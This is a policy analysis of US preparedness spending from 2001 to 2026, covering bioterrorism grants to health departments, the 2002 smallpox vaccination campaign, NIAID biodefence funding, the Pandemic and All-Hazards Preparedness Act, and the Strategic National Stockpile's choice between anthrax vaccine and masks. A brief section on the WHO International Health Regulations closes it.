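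Legal protection was also slow. Democratic lawmakers complained in 2026 that DHS was still holding more than $600 million of the previous year's money, News From The States reported. Olson pointed out that the threat of a cutoff can force a government to negotiate before any court has ruled. A county that needs to pay its bomb squad may accept a condition that a judge would later have struck down.

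A narrow purpose obstructs sensible changes as well as abusive ones. Suppose FEMA concluded from a good risk register that Gulf Coast states should spend a fifth of their terrorism grants on flood evacuation. On Ali's reasoning, FEMA would probably need to show that the work also prepared those states for attacks, and some of it, such as buying boats, might not meet that test. Congress could cut the terrorism grants and raise the emergency management grant in any year's budget, and the balance has moved that way since 2005. Changing the purpose of the existing grants would take a new law. Congress passed such a change for civil defence in 1993 and 1994, but only after the Cold War had ended.

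## Bioterrorism funding and ordinary public health, 2001 to 2019

Counterterrorism money was more likely to help with ordinary emergencies in public health than in emergency management, because a health department does much the same work in a deliberate epidemic as in a natural one. It has to spot unusual cases, identify the germ, warn doctors and hand out drugs or vaccine. Supporters of spending against bioterrorism, the deliberate release of germs or toxins, therefore promised that it would also rebuild laboratories, disease surveillance and local health departments.

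The spending followed letters containing anthrax spores that were sent through the US mail in the autumn of 2001. *Anthrax Bioterrorism* (Hughes and Gerberding, 2002) reports 22 cases, including five deaths. In January 2002 President Bush signed a $2.9 billion appropriation to counter bioterrorism. About $1.1 billion of it was for preparedness, surveillance and hospital capacity, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories. States received their share through grants from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS.

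The terms of these grants allowed for everyday public health work. *Capacity of State and Territorial Health Agencies to Prevent Foodborne Illness* reports that CDC's criteria for bioterrorism preparedness included having a formal team to investigate outbreaks and paying for training in food-borne disease. Just before the money arrived, 30 percent of the agencies surveyed did not report having such a team, and only 54 percent could send a broadcast fax to emergency departments.

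Some public health experts doubted the promise from the start. Johns Hopkins Public Health, a university magazine, reported in 2001 that a bill in Congress offered $1.5 billion for "rebuilding the public health response system" but earmarked most of it for developing antibiotics and vaccines. Sidel, Gould and Cohen (2002), in *Bioterrorism Preparedness*, objected to building long-term capacity on a threat that might be exaggerated. They feared that uncritical partnership with military and police agencies would weaken efforts to prevent more significant dangers, such as emerging infections and pollution.

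### What the grants did for health departments

Early studies found gains. *Has Bioterrorism Preparedness Improved Public Health?* (Staiti, Katz and Hoadley, 2003) reports, from visits to 12 communities, that public health had become more visible and credible and that its infrastructure was stronger. RAND, a research organisation, visited 44 communities in 17 states and ran more than 30 simulated emergencies. Its *Emergency Preparedness Is Stimulating Changes in Public Health Practice* reports some benefit from new partnerships, new technology and workforce changes.

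The grants also paid for staff. In December 2001 North Carolina set up seven regional teams, each serving between 7 and 17 local health departments. By 2006 most states had preparedness regions, with more than half of these regions created since 2001, according to *Changes in public health preparedness services provided to local health departments*. Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories hired staff, bought equipment and began to offer molecular typing, which can show whether scattered cases come from the same strain. This is as useful for outbreaks from contaminated food as it is for attacks.

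It is harder to say how much safer this made anyone, because every state received money and researchers had no unfunded states for comparison. A working group convened by the Century Foundation, a think tank, found considerable improvements but warned that without clear standards for preparedness the money might not produce an effective response (summarised in Infection Control Today's *Are Bioterrorism Dollars Making Us Safer*). GAO made the same criticism of grants to police and firefighters. RAND later found that a federal programme in 72 metropolitan areas appeared to have made health agencies better at handing out medicines quickly after an attack or a natural outbreak, but it did not compare the programme with other public health priorities (reported in Infection Control Today's *Study Finds Improved Preparedness Disease Outbreaks and Bioterror*).

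State budgets were also in crisis. Markowitz and Rosner, in a report for the Milbank Memorial Fund, concluded that the states' financial troubles, together with the federal government's shift of focus to smallpox and the war in Iraq, had "lessened the early potential" to improve health services. A state that used its federal grant to keep an epidemiologist it would otherwise have laid off avoided a loss but added no staff. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much federal money merely replaced state money.

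Natural outbreaks soon tested the new capacity. West Nile virus and SARS, a respiratory disease that killed nearly 800 people worldwide, required training and communications similar to those needed for an attack. SARS still put enormous strain on many American health agencies. After the H5N1 bird flu virus reappeared in people in 2003, the federal government gave state health departments $550 million to prepare for pandemic influenza, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. When H1N1 influenza spread in 2009, the government added emergency money to the preparedness grants. The bioterrorism grants supplied staff and plans that were useful in natural epidemics, but officials evidently did not think the grants were enough.

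CDC's preparedness funds for state and local health departments also fell by more than 38 percent between fiscal 2005 and 2012, according to *Can Merging the Roles of Public Health Preparedness and Emergency Management*. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations*, a 2017 article, reported that the main grant was 40 percent below its 2006 peak and that local health departments had lost more than 51,000 jobs since 2008. The job losses began during a recession and weren't confined to preparedness staff. Even so, the article cited CDC's finding that nearly all health departments could mobilise staff in an emergency and distribute medical countermeasures, which had not been true before September 11.

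### The smallpox vaccination campaign

The clearest case of bioterrorism work competing with ordinary services began on December 13, 2002, when Bush announced that the government would offer smallpox vaccine to health workers. The World Health Organization had declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and Bush said there was no information that an attack was imminent. The concern was that terrorists or a hostile state might hold secret stocks of the virus, which kills about 30 percent of those it infects. Vaccination within three days of exposure can prevent the disease, so teams of vaccinated workers could investigate an outbreak, treat patients and vaccinate the people around them.

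CDC planned to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers against smallpox in 30 days, then up to 10 million more health workers, police and firefighters. GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003) found that after ten weeks only 31,297 people had been vaccinated, about 6 percent of the first target. By the end of July 2004 the total was 39,579, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), a review by a committee that advised CDC during the campaign. The armed forces, which made vaccination compulsory for designated personnel, vaccinated more than 631,000.

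Many civilian health workers were unwilling to accept a known risk for an uncertain benefit. The smallpox vaccine contains a live virus that can spread to patients and family members. Congress did not pass a compensation plan for people injured by the vaccine until April 2003, three months after the campaign started. In late March, three people died of heart attacks within weeks of vaccination. Later study found no more heart attack deaths than expected in such a group, but the vaccine does seem to cause some cases of heart inflammation. The campaign never recovered, and CDC then suggested that 50,000 vaccinated workers might be enough, but gave no evidence for that number.

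Health departments complained that the campaign was taking money and staff from other work. CDC had estimated the cost at $10 to $15 per person, but this left out much of the planning and training. Associations of state and local health officials later found average costs of $265 and $204 per person. HHS offered $100 million in extra funding in May 2003, but one local official told Congress that this was too late for her agency, which had already "cut other commitments".

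At those averages, the 39,579 vaccinations cost between $8 million and $10 million. That is about 1 percent of a year's preparedness grants, though it may not include the time agency staff spent preparing for volunteers who never came. The campaign's failure limited the damage to other services, because by one estimate the second stage would have cost $600 million to $1 billion, which could have used up most of a year's grants on one disease.

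The campaign had some wider benefits. In May and June 2003, monkeypox, a disease related to smallpox, spread from pet prairie dogs to people in six states, with 71 reported cases. Health agencies said that the smallpox work had helped doctors recognise poxvirus diseases more readily, and that trained vaccinators and vaccine were available. The Institute of Medicine committee considered this evidence anecdotal. It also noted that CDC didn't hear about the outbreak for 13 days, a delay that could have been deadly with smallpox.

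Cohen, Gould and Sidel (2004), in *The pitfalls of bioterrorism preparedness*, argued that such programmes had contributed to death, illness and waste "without evidence of benefit". They had good reason to doubt the threat, because the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the evidence of smallpox virus in Iraq was weak. Their claim about deaths is less certain. The heart attacks may have been coincidental, although two expert panels concluded that several vaccinations, including smallpox, may have triggered the death of a 22-year-old reservist. "Without evidence of benefit" is too sweeping for bioterrorism preparedness as a whole, given what Staiti and RAND had found.

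Cohen and colleagues also argued that biodefence could create the danger it was meant to reduce, because additional secret military laboratories would lead to more accidental or deliberate releases. Investigators had linked the 2001 anthrax spores to such laboratories in the US. If this argument was right, some of the spending raised expected harm, and cutting it would have been worthwhile even if the savings had gone unspent.

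### The microbiologists' letter of 2005

A similar dispute broke out over research funding. In March 2005 the journal *Science* published an open letter from 758 microbiologists to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The signatories had received NIH grants or helped to award them, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, who organised the letter, had compared grants awarded from 1996 to 2000 with those awarded from 2001 to January 2005. Grants mentioning germs that the government considered likely weapons rose from 33 to 497. Grants for other disease-causing microbes fell from 627 to 457, and grants for harmless microbes that scientists use as models fell from 490 to 289. The signatories complained of a "diversion of research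 funds from projects of high public health importance".

The NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases, NIAID, denied that it had diverted anything. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) gives these figures:

| NIAID research | Fiscal 2000 | Fiscal 2003 | Fiscal 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-biodefence budget | $1,744 million | $2,445 million | $2,646 million |
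| Biodefence budget | $33 million | $1,162 million | $1,658 million |
| Non-biodefence project grants | 3,168 | 3,478 | 3,280 |
| Biodefence project grants | 82 | 491 | 887 |

Non-biodefence research fell from 98 percent of NIAID's budget to 61 percent, but its funding rose by about half. NIAID argued that the biodefence money was additional, because the administration had already decided to spend it and would have given it to another agency if not to NIH.

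The institute also criticised Ebright's method. His second period was eight months shorter than the first, though the falls are still about 16 and 32 percent after adjusting for that. A better objection is that he counted grants from only four review panels, while the number of panels handling research on how bacteria function had grown from 21 to 30, so some of the missing grants had probably gone through other panels. The "biodefence" label also covered common diseases, including influenza and drug-resistant tuberculosis. Funding for research on *Salmonella*, a frequent cause of food poisoning, rose by 270 percent between 2000 and 2004, and NIAID attributed much of the growth in increases like this to biodefence money.

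NIAID was more convincing than its critics on whether biodefence had diverted money from other research, at least up to 2003. After that, the number of non-biodefence grants fell by 198 in two years while biodefence grants rose by 396. NIAID attributed the fall to the rising cost of each grant as its budget levelled off. New money can also be misallocated, and NIAID did not try to show that $1.6 billion a year saved more lives in biodefence than it would have saved in research on other diseases. Seventy-seven of NIH's own scientists joined the criticism in a letter, which Miller covered in *NIH scientists criticize agency*, and the director agreed to meet the organisers.

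### The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act

In 2006 Congress put many of these health programmes under a broader heading with the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act. The Act confirmed HHS as the leader of the federal medical response to emergencies, gave it an Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, and created an agency, BARDA, to help bring new medical countermeasures through late-stage development. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024) traces the law to the reorganisation after September 11 and Hurricane Katrina, and to fears in 2005 of a bird flu pandemic.

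The new name suggests a bigger change than the Act made. A 2002 law had already extended the national stockpile's mission to public health emergencies other than bioterrorism, and CDC's grants already covered food-borne disease. Federal spending on pandemic influenza had also begun to grow before the Act passed. The larger change was in who was in charge. *Never Forget, Always Prepare* (2026), published by ASPR, the office the Act created, says that some federal medical teams had waited for clear instructions on September 11. The Act put those teams under the new Assistant Secretary. It gave HHS an all-hazards mandate, but CDC continued to run the main grant to health departments and Congress still funded the programmes separately.

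The broader purpose also didn't protect the grants, which peaked in the year the Act passed and then declined. That may count as dilution if legislators cared less about general preparedness than about bioterrorism. But the anthrax letters were also growing more distant, and the recession put pressure on budgets, so the timing alone doesn't show that the new name caused the decline.

Congress has renewed the Act twice, each time in response to recent outbreaks. The 2013 renewal followed the H1N1 pandemic, which had mainly affected children, and added provisions for their medical needs. The 2019 renewal followed Ebola and Zika and brought in several CDC programmes on infectious disease. Both renewals broadened the law, which has since made it harder to renew. In 2023 House Republicans and the Senate health committee disagreed over whether a preparedness bill should deal with drug shortages.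 In December 2024 Congress removed the renewal from a spending package after President-elect Trump's transition team objected to the package's size and scope. Murphy (2026), in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, partly blames the delay on the "sheer size" of the bill.

Congress had still not renewed the Act by late November 2026. Many of its provisions expired in September 2023, though Congress temporarily extended several, at one point until September 30, 2025, according to a later Congressional Research Service update. On November 24, 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Neal Dunn introduced a new version whose title keeps "all-hazards" but drops "pandemic" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026).

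Funding has continued despite the lapse, because most of the expired provisions only authorised spending and Congress can fund a programme without them. In fiscal 2024, for example, Congress kept paying for the grants to health departments and hospitals. The annual budget is the more immediate threat. The White House proposed cutting the HHS preparedness office by $356 million for fiscal 2027, according to McGill (2026) in *White House budget would imperil already-strained public health system*.

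## What the Strategic National Stockpile bought, 1999 to 2026

Congress reserved the largest preparedness grants for terrorism, but it let the Secretary of Health and Human Services choose which threats the Strategic National Stockpile should cover, so the Stockpile's purchases are a better test of what officials do with a broad mandate. From fiscal 2015 to 2021, they spent about three-quarters of its purchasing budget on anthrax and smallpox. When COVID-19 arrived, the Stockpile held 12.6 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that protect health workers from airborne germs. The government later decided that a 90-day supply was 300 million, a rate of use at which the masks on hand would have lasted less than four days.

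Congress created the stockpile in 1999 with $51 million, mainly to prepare for chemical or biological attacks. After September 11 and the anthrax letters, Congress raised the appropriation to $645 million for fiscal 2002. Kuiken and Gottron's *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2023), a Congressional Research Service report, shows annual appropriations between roughly $300 million and $610 million from then until fiscal 2019.

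Officials have mostly used the Stockpile in natural emergencies. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) lists Hurricane Katrina, the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19. For Zika, Stockpile staff obtained insect repellent and assembled prevention kits for pregnant women. But past use is a weak guide to what a reserve should hold, because a reserve is partly meant for disasters that haven't happened yet.

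Some of the stockpile's contents are useful in many emergencies. "Push packages" of antibiotics, intravenous fluids and bandages can reach any part of the country within 12 hours, and other kits can turn a building into a medical station for up to 250 patients. Other items have only one use, such as the nerve agent antidote held in containers at more than 1,340 local sites because victims need it within minutes.

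### How HHS chooses what to buy

The choice begins with a threat assessment, in which DHS decides which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents pose a serious enough threat to affect national security. HHS then works out what exposure to each would do to public health and which medical countermeasures the country would need.

The Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE) advises on what to buy. HHS set it up in 2006 with experts from its own agencies and others, including DHS and the Defense Department. PHEMCE considers natural and accidental threats as well as attacks, so it can also recommend supplies for an influenza pandemic.

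Until 2017 its advice came from a year-long annual review. Officials compared the Stockpile's contents with the quantity of each product that it ought to hold, which depended on threat assessments and on how many people would need treatment in particular scenarios. Experts also ranked the products on five weighted criteria:

- how critical the product would be in an emergency;
- how many other threats it could help with;
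- how well it works;
- how easy and cheap it is to maintain;
- how readily people can use it.

Officials then drew up a spending plan to fit the expected budget. They had to plan about three years ahead because of the federal budget cycle. In May 2017, for example, they finished reviewing the stock held in March 2016 to guide purchases in fiscal 2019.

The criterion about other threats favors capacity that is useful against several threats, which should have helped masks. But none of the five criteria, as GAO describes them, covers how likely a threat is or how many lives a product would save per dollar. Likelihood could affect the threat assessments, but these mainly served to determine how much of each product to hold. Neither the procedure nor the legal test for new purchases required anyone to compare what another dollar would do against different threats.

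The annual reviews then stopped. ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, began reorganising PHEMCE after 2017 because it thought decisions were taking too long. Nobody was left responsible for the reviews, and ASPR completed none in 2017, 2018 or 2019, although the law required them. For fiscal 2020 to 2022, officials relied on the 2016 review and on instructions from the Assistant Secretary who headed ASPR.

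The missing reviews were a serious lapse, but they can't explain the shortage of masks in early 2020. They would have guided purchases only from fiscal 2020, which began in October 2019. Completed reviews had guided the purchases of the previous five years. Most of the recommended quantities were also the same in 2021 as in 2015. Officials told GAO that this stability was deliberate, because manufacturers need to know what the government will want.

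### Project BioShield and the cost of replacing expired stock

Companies have little reason to develop a smallpox drug that nobody may ever need, so Congress created Project BioShield in 2004 to guarantee them a buyer. Congress set aside $5.6 billion for ten years of purchases but later cancelled or moved more than $1.8 billion of it. HHS could use the money to buy products that the commercial market did not supply, even before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved them. Since fiscal 2014, Congress has funded the programme annually.

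By 2023 HHS had used BioShield to add 25 products to the Stockpile, including treatments for botulism, nerve agents and radiation. These products expire, and once the FDA has approved one, the Stockpile normally pays for replacements from its own appropriation, although BioShield funds have sometimes helped cover the cost. The FDA-approved shelf life is four years for an anthrax vaccine and seven for a smallpox antiviral pill, and testing can extend the shelf life of some stock.

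Around 2007 the Stockpile held about 10 million doses of anthrax vaccine. Each dose lasts four years, so maintaining a reserve of that size takes 2.5 million new doses every year. At $30 a dose, a little less than the recent price, replacing expired doses would cost $75 million a year without enlarging the reserve.

Much of the Stockpile's anthrax vaccine expired unused while the Defense Department was buying its own supply for troops. GAO warned that the government could waste $100 million a year unless the two departments coordinated, according to HeraldNet's *Anthrax shots are going to waste, GAO reports*. The departments then merged their stocks so that troops would get doses close to expiry, ProPublica reported. This depended on a second user, which most of the Stockpile's specialised products lack.

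These costs left little money for anything new. In December 2019, HHS projected that countermeasures for anthrax and smallpox would cost $1.04 billion in fiscal 2022. Congress appropriated $845 million for the entire Stockpile that year, so even if BioShield paid part of the cost, these countermeasures could have used most of the budget. Officials told GAO that for years most of the Stockpile's appropriation had gone to maintaining what it already held.

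### Purchases before COVID-19

HHS spent about $4.8 billion on products for the Stockpile from fiscal 2015 to 2021, not counting COVID-19 relief money. Nearly $3.5 billion went to products for anthrax and smallpox. The rest covered threats such as Ebola, pandemic influenza, botulism, and chemical and nuclear attacks. HHS spent about $6 million, or 0.1 percent, on protective equipment, almost all of it in the last two years. It made no purchase of protective equipment above $1 million between fiscal 2015 and 2019, though it spent $33 million on ventilators in those years.

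HHS had less freedom than these totals suggest. Only $2.7 billion came from the Stockpile's own appropriation. Another $1.5 billion came from BioShield and $477 million from Congress's Ebola funding, neither of which HHS could easily have spent on masks. Congress had made part of the choice itself by funding BioShield on this scale.

The response to the 2009 influenza pandemic depleted the Stockpile's masks, and HHS then repeatedly gave other products priority over replacing them, according to Kuiken and Gottron. HHS did replace some, since ASPR officials told GAO that most of the protective equipment held before COVID-19 dated from the 2009 response. By 2020 much of this equipment was about ten years old.

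GAO's inventory figures show how small the supply was:

| Item | December 2019 | October 2020 | February 2022 | 90-day goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | 12.6 million | 107 million | 626 million | 300 million |
| Surgical masks | 30.8 million | 157 million | 412 million | 400 million |
| Gloves | 16.9 million | 2 million | 4.3 billion | 4.5 billion |
| Gowns or coveralls | 4.8 million | 1 million | 79 million | 265 million |
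| Ventilators | 19,000 | 150,000 | 158,000 | 168,000 |

In December 2019, the stockpile held 4 percent of the later goal for N95s and less than half of 1 percent of the goal for gloves. By October 2020, the government had obtained more masks and ventilators, but it held fewer gloves and gowns than before the pandemic.

Officials set these goals during the pandemic, so it would be unfair to blame their predecessors for missing them. ASPR described the Stockpile as a short-term stopgap that was never designed to supply the whole country for months. Kuiken and Gottron concluded that demand would probably have exceeded supply even if HHS had replaced everything it used in 2009. More masks would have given hospitals extra days or weeks to find other suppliers but would not have prevented the shortage.

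### Emergent and the anthrax vaccine

Much of the anthrax money went to one company, Emergent BioSolutions of Maryland. In 1998, under the name BioPort, it bought the licence for the vaccine BioThrax from the State of Michigan for $25 million. The government tried to bring in a rival, VaxGen. In 2005 Representative Christopher Shays criticised a BioShield plan to spend $800 million on VaxGen's "untested vaccine", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Vaccine Costs High, Yet Uncertainties Are Many*. BioThrax was still the only licensed anthrax vaccine in 2021.

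In March 2021 The New York Times published an investigation of the Stockpile based on more than 40,000 pages of documents and interviews with more than 60 people. It found that the financial interests of a few biotech companies, including Emergent, had largely driven budget decisions. Masks and other pandemic supplies had repeatedly lost out, according to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation*. The White House promised an audit, and President Biden cancelled a visit to an Emergent plant.

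In April the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2021) and the House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry with a letter to the company. Citing the newspaper, they said that a dose of anthrax vaccine had cost about $3.35 in 1998, about $28 by 2010 and more than $30 by 2021. They also said that the vaccine had taken nearly half the Stockpile's budget for most of the previous decade.

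The complaint in the letter was that Emergent had used a longer shelf life to justify higher prices. In 2009 the FDA extended the vaccine's shelf life from three years to four. A reserve of 10 million doses then needs 2.5 million replacements a year instead of 3.3 million, which should cut the cost by a quarter. But Emergent raised its price and received about $30 million more for doses it had already delivered. Some increase was defensible, because a dose that lasts a third longer is worth more to the buyer, but a price increase of a third would cancel the government's savings.

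Robert Kadlec, who became Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response (ASPR) in 2017, had previously earned at least $360,000 in consulting fees from Emergent, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis's *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021). Emergent had encouraged the government to move the Stockpile from CDC to ASPR, which HHS did in 2018. In the months before the pandemic, Kadlec's office awarded the company roughly $3 billion in long-term contracts to address anthrax and other bioterrorism threats.

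These ties are a good reason to examine the later contracts, but they can't explain the whole pattern, because anthrax vaccine had taken a large share of the budget for years before Kadlec took office. He described the trade-off openly: "If I could spend less on anthrax replenishment, I could buy more N95s."

The congressional inquiry never settled whether Emergent's influence had caused the mask shortage. Its final report, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), is mostly about the company's separate contract to make COVID-19 vaccines. Its main finding was that poor quality control had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses. Emergent disputed that number, saying that it is very difficult to convert unfinished batches into doses. The case that anthrax vaccine displaced masks therefore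 rests on the newspaper's reporting, Kadlec's remark and the budget figures.

The budget figures support "nearly half" only on some ways of counting. GAO found that a single manufacturer, which it did not name, sold the Stockpile four anthrax and smallpox products for $1.7 billion between fiscal 2015 and 2021. This was probably Emergent. The sales were about 35 percent of all the products HHS bought. They equaled 40 percent of the Stockpile's own appropriations over those years, but only 20 percent when BioShield funding is included. In some years, the share was higher. In 2020, the government spent more than $370 million on Emergent's anthrax vaccine, over half of the Stockpile's $705 million appropriation that year.

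A high price is also a different problem from choosing the wrong threat. If HHS had paid half as much per dose in 2020, it could have bought the same protection against anthrax and had $185 million left for masks. The extra $185 million went to a supplier's costs or margins without buying more protection, so anthrax's share of the budget overstates how much extra protection the country received.

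### Whether the money was misallocated

The main defence of these purchases is that specialised products have almost no buyers other than governments. Only governments want large quantities of anthrax vaccine, while hospitals buy masks every day and factories make them whether or not the government orders any. A fair comparison would count everything the country spends on each kind of protection, including the masks that hospitals buy for themselves, which the Stockpile's budget leaves out.

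Losing an order could also lead a manufacturer to close its factory. The 2016 review identified five products that HHS should keep buying so that manufacturers would stay in production, and four of them were for anthrax and smallpox. In March 2024, Emergent BioSolutions announced that it would furlough about 130 workers at its plant in Lansing, Michigan, because the government had not made clear when it would buy anthrax vaccine or how much.

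But the market for masks does fail in a pandemic, because every hospital wants more at the same time. A hospital that stocks up in advance has to pay every year for storage and for masks that may expire. If its stockpile kept an outbreak from spreading, much of the benefit would go to people elsewhere. Hospitals therefore tend to hold too few masks, and a public reserve can make up some of the shortfall.

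Smallpox and anthrax should also be assessed separately, because a large reserve is easier to justify for smallpox. Smallpox spreads from person to person and most people have no immunity, so one attack could start an epidemic. Anthrax doesn't spread between people, and antibiotics can often cure it if treatment starts early. The Stockpile also supplied smallpox vaccine for use against monkeypox during the 2022 outbreak. But it already has enough smallpox vaccine for a nationwide campaign, so buying more would add little, except to replace old doses.

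An example with invented probabilities shows what the choice between anthrax vaccine and masks depends on. Suppose HHS has $12 million, enough for 400,000 doses of vaccine at $30 each or 12 million N95s at an assumed $1 each, including storage. The masks would nearly double the December 2019 stock. Both products last four years. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an anthrax attack large enough to exhaust the existing vaccine, in which case the extra doses save 2,000 lives. There is also a 1 in 50 chance each year of a pandemic in which masks run out, in which case the extra masks save 200 lives.

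Over four years, the vaccine averts 8 expected deaths (4 × 1/1,000 × 2,000) and the masks avert 16 (4 × 1/50 × 200). Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Deaths averted by vaccine | Deaths averted by masks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 16 |
| The attack is twice as likely | 16 | 16 |
| Hospitals store one mask fewer for every two that HHS buys | 8 | 8 |
| The existing vaccine is enough for any attack | 0 | 16 |

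Masks do at least as well in every row, but a slightly higher chance of attack, or a slightly larger cut in hospitals' own stocks, would reverse the result in the second or third. The 1 in 50 probability for masks is probably too low, because pandemics exhausted the Stockpile's supply in 2009 and again in 2020. There is no similar record for anthrax. The 2001 letters infected only 22 people, too few to strain a reserve of millions of doses. In 2012 the Director of National Intelligence assessed the anthrax threat from lone attackers as low, but that is not evidence about the threat from a hostile state.

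Taking $12 million from the anthrax vaccine budget for this purchase would have created little risk of closing a factory, because that is about 3 percent of what the government spent on Emergent's anthrax vaccine in 2020. The risk would matter if HHS proposed to cancel most of the vaccine order. Reaching the later goal of 300 million N95s would have cost about $287 million at the assumed price, or 8 percent of anthrax and smallpox spending from fiscal 2015 to 2021. The last masks bought would have been worth less than the first, and HHS would eventually have had to replace them all.

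HHS's own experts had also doubted the value of holding so much anthrax vaccine. Several annual reviews proposed reducing the Stockpile's supply, and the 2015 review proposed cutting anthrax antibiotics too. The experts proposed these cuts to fit the budget, not to make room for masks, but the cuts suggest that they thought some other purchases were worth more.

There is a good case that HHS misallocated money at the margin. It spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on anthrax and smallpox countermeasures and almost nothing on protective equipment, though the 2009 pandemic had just used up its masks. Shifting a few percent of that money to protective equipment would probably have reduced expected harm. It is much harder to show that three-quarters was the wrong share for anthrax and smallpox, because the government has to pay nearly the full cost of those countermeasures and only part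 of the cost of masks.

### The Stockpile since COVID-19

In fiscal 2020 and 2021, ASPR committed $6.1 billion of emergency relief funds from Congress to pandemic supplies that went into the Stockpile, mostly protective equipment and ventilators. This was more than HHS had spent on all the Stockpile's other purchases over seven years. ASPR also committed $1.1 billion to contracts with companies to store and distribute supplies.

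The new supplies have running costs. ASPR expected to pay $111 million a year to store and maintain its ventilators, about 13 percent of the Stockpile's regular appropriation for fiscal 2022. Only two people in the branch that looked after protective equipment were experts in it.

Hospitals could use masks before they expire, which should make masks cheaper to keep in date than anthrax vaccine, but the Stockpile had no legal authority to sell its stock, and ASPR asked Congress for that power. The government can also pay a supplier to hold extra masks and keep selling the oldest ones to its usual customers. HHS ended all such contracts in 2017 because it thought they weren't cost-effective or did too little for preparedness. It revived them during the pandemic, but officials said that rotating protective equipment in this way was generally more expensive than storing it. In January 2022, the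 government began giving 400 million of its N95s to the public.

Congressional criticism continued after the emergency. In *E&C Republicans Question ASPR over Mismanagement of the Strategic National Stockpile*, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee accused ASPR of "a series of failed acquisitions" that had left the Stockpile dangerously short of resources.

The regular budget has grown, but its priorities have changed less than the shortage of 2020 might suggest. For fiscal 2024, ASPR gave priority to maintaining existing products and buying specialised ones that lacked a significant commercial market, such as drugs for acute radiation syndrome. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* again puts the emphasis on maintaining existing stock, and its summary does not mention masks. It asks for:

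| Programme | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic National Stockpile | $1,000 million | $938 million |
| Project BioShield | $850 million | $725 million |
| Grants for hospital preparedness | $240 million | $0 |

Part of the Stockpile's proposed cut comes from moving its federal staff's salaries to another budget line, while BioShield's cut is clearer. The White House proposed spending less on developing and buying specialised products as well as on hospitals, so the request does not simply shift money from natural threats to deliberate ones. Congress had not settled the matter by mid-November 2026, when the Senate Appropriations Committee released its own bill, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026).

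Either amount is far below what officials have said the Stockpile needs. The President's budget for fiscal 2022 included a professional estimate of $1.8 billion for that year, to maintain existing stock and take over products whose development the government had supported. Congress provided less than half. The law also requires a five-year budget plan for medical countermeasures, updated every year. The plan for fiscal 2018 to 2022 warned that paying for both old and new products meant accepting more risk across the range of threats. One ASPR official told GAO that buying every recommended quantity would cost billions more each year, but the office had never estimated the full cost.

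These estimates show that the Stockpile cannot buy everything on its list, but they are a poor guide to what it should buy first. The 2020 and 2021 reviews recommended closing every gap without ranking the gaps by risk, and assumed unlimited money. If the Stockpile spent a larger budget on that basis, it could still buy products that would save fewer lives before it bought masks.

States could hold more masks themselves, but as of 2023 federal law did not require them to keep any medical stockpile. They also lacked access to the federal programme that tests whether expired drugs are still safe, so their reserves could cost more to maintain. Congress created a pilot programme in the 2023 appropriations act to help states build stockpiles, but ASPR's budget table for fiscal 2025 to 2027 has no separate line for it. States that want a reserve of masks must therefore pay for it from their own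 budgets or from broader federal grants. The White House proposes to abolish the hospital preparedness grants, which are among those that states may use to prepare to receive and store supplies from the Stockpile.

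## All-hazards rules in global health security, 2005 to 2026

Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted an all-hazards rule in 2005, when they rewrote the International Health Regulations. The Regulations are legally binding rules on detecting, reporting and containing diseases that could cross borders. The 1969 version covered six diseases, and by 1981 only cholera, plague and yellow fever were left. SARS was not on the list, so when it appeared in southern China in late 2002, the Regulations did not require China to report it.

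The new Regulations, in force since 2007, mainly use a test instead of a list to determine what countries must report. They define disease as a harmful illness or medical condition "irrespective of origin or source", which covers chemical leaks, radiation and deliberate attacks as well as natural outbreaks. Officials who learn of a worrying event ask whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. WHO's Director-General, advised by a committee of experts, then decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The Regulations also keep a short list of diseases for which countries must report even one case: smallpox, SARS, wild polio and any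 new type of human influenza.

WHO has applied the Regulations more narrowly than the definition suggests. All eight emergencies it declared between 2009 and 2024 involved infectious diseases. The Regulations cover almost any sudden event, but an emergency must also be "extraordinary", so they do little about diseases that are always present. Malaria and tuberculosis each kill far more people in a normal year than Ebola ever has, but they are not extraordinary in the countries where they kill the most.

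### How WHO scores countries

The Regulations require every country to maintain core capacities but provide no money for them. Each year, governments use a five-level scale to grade themselves on 15 capacities, including laboratories, surveillance, staff, food safety, chemical events and radiation emergencies. Since 2016, they have also been able to invite outside experts to grade them on 19 areas in a Joint External Evaluation.

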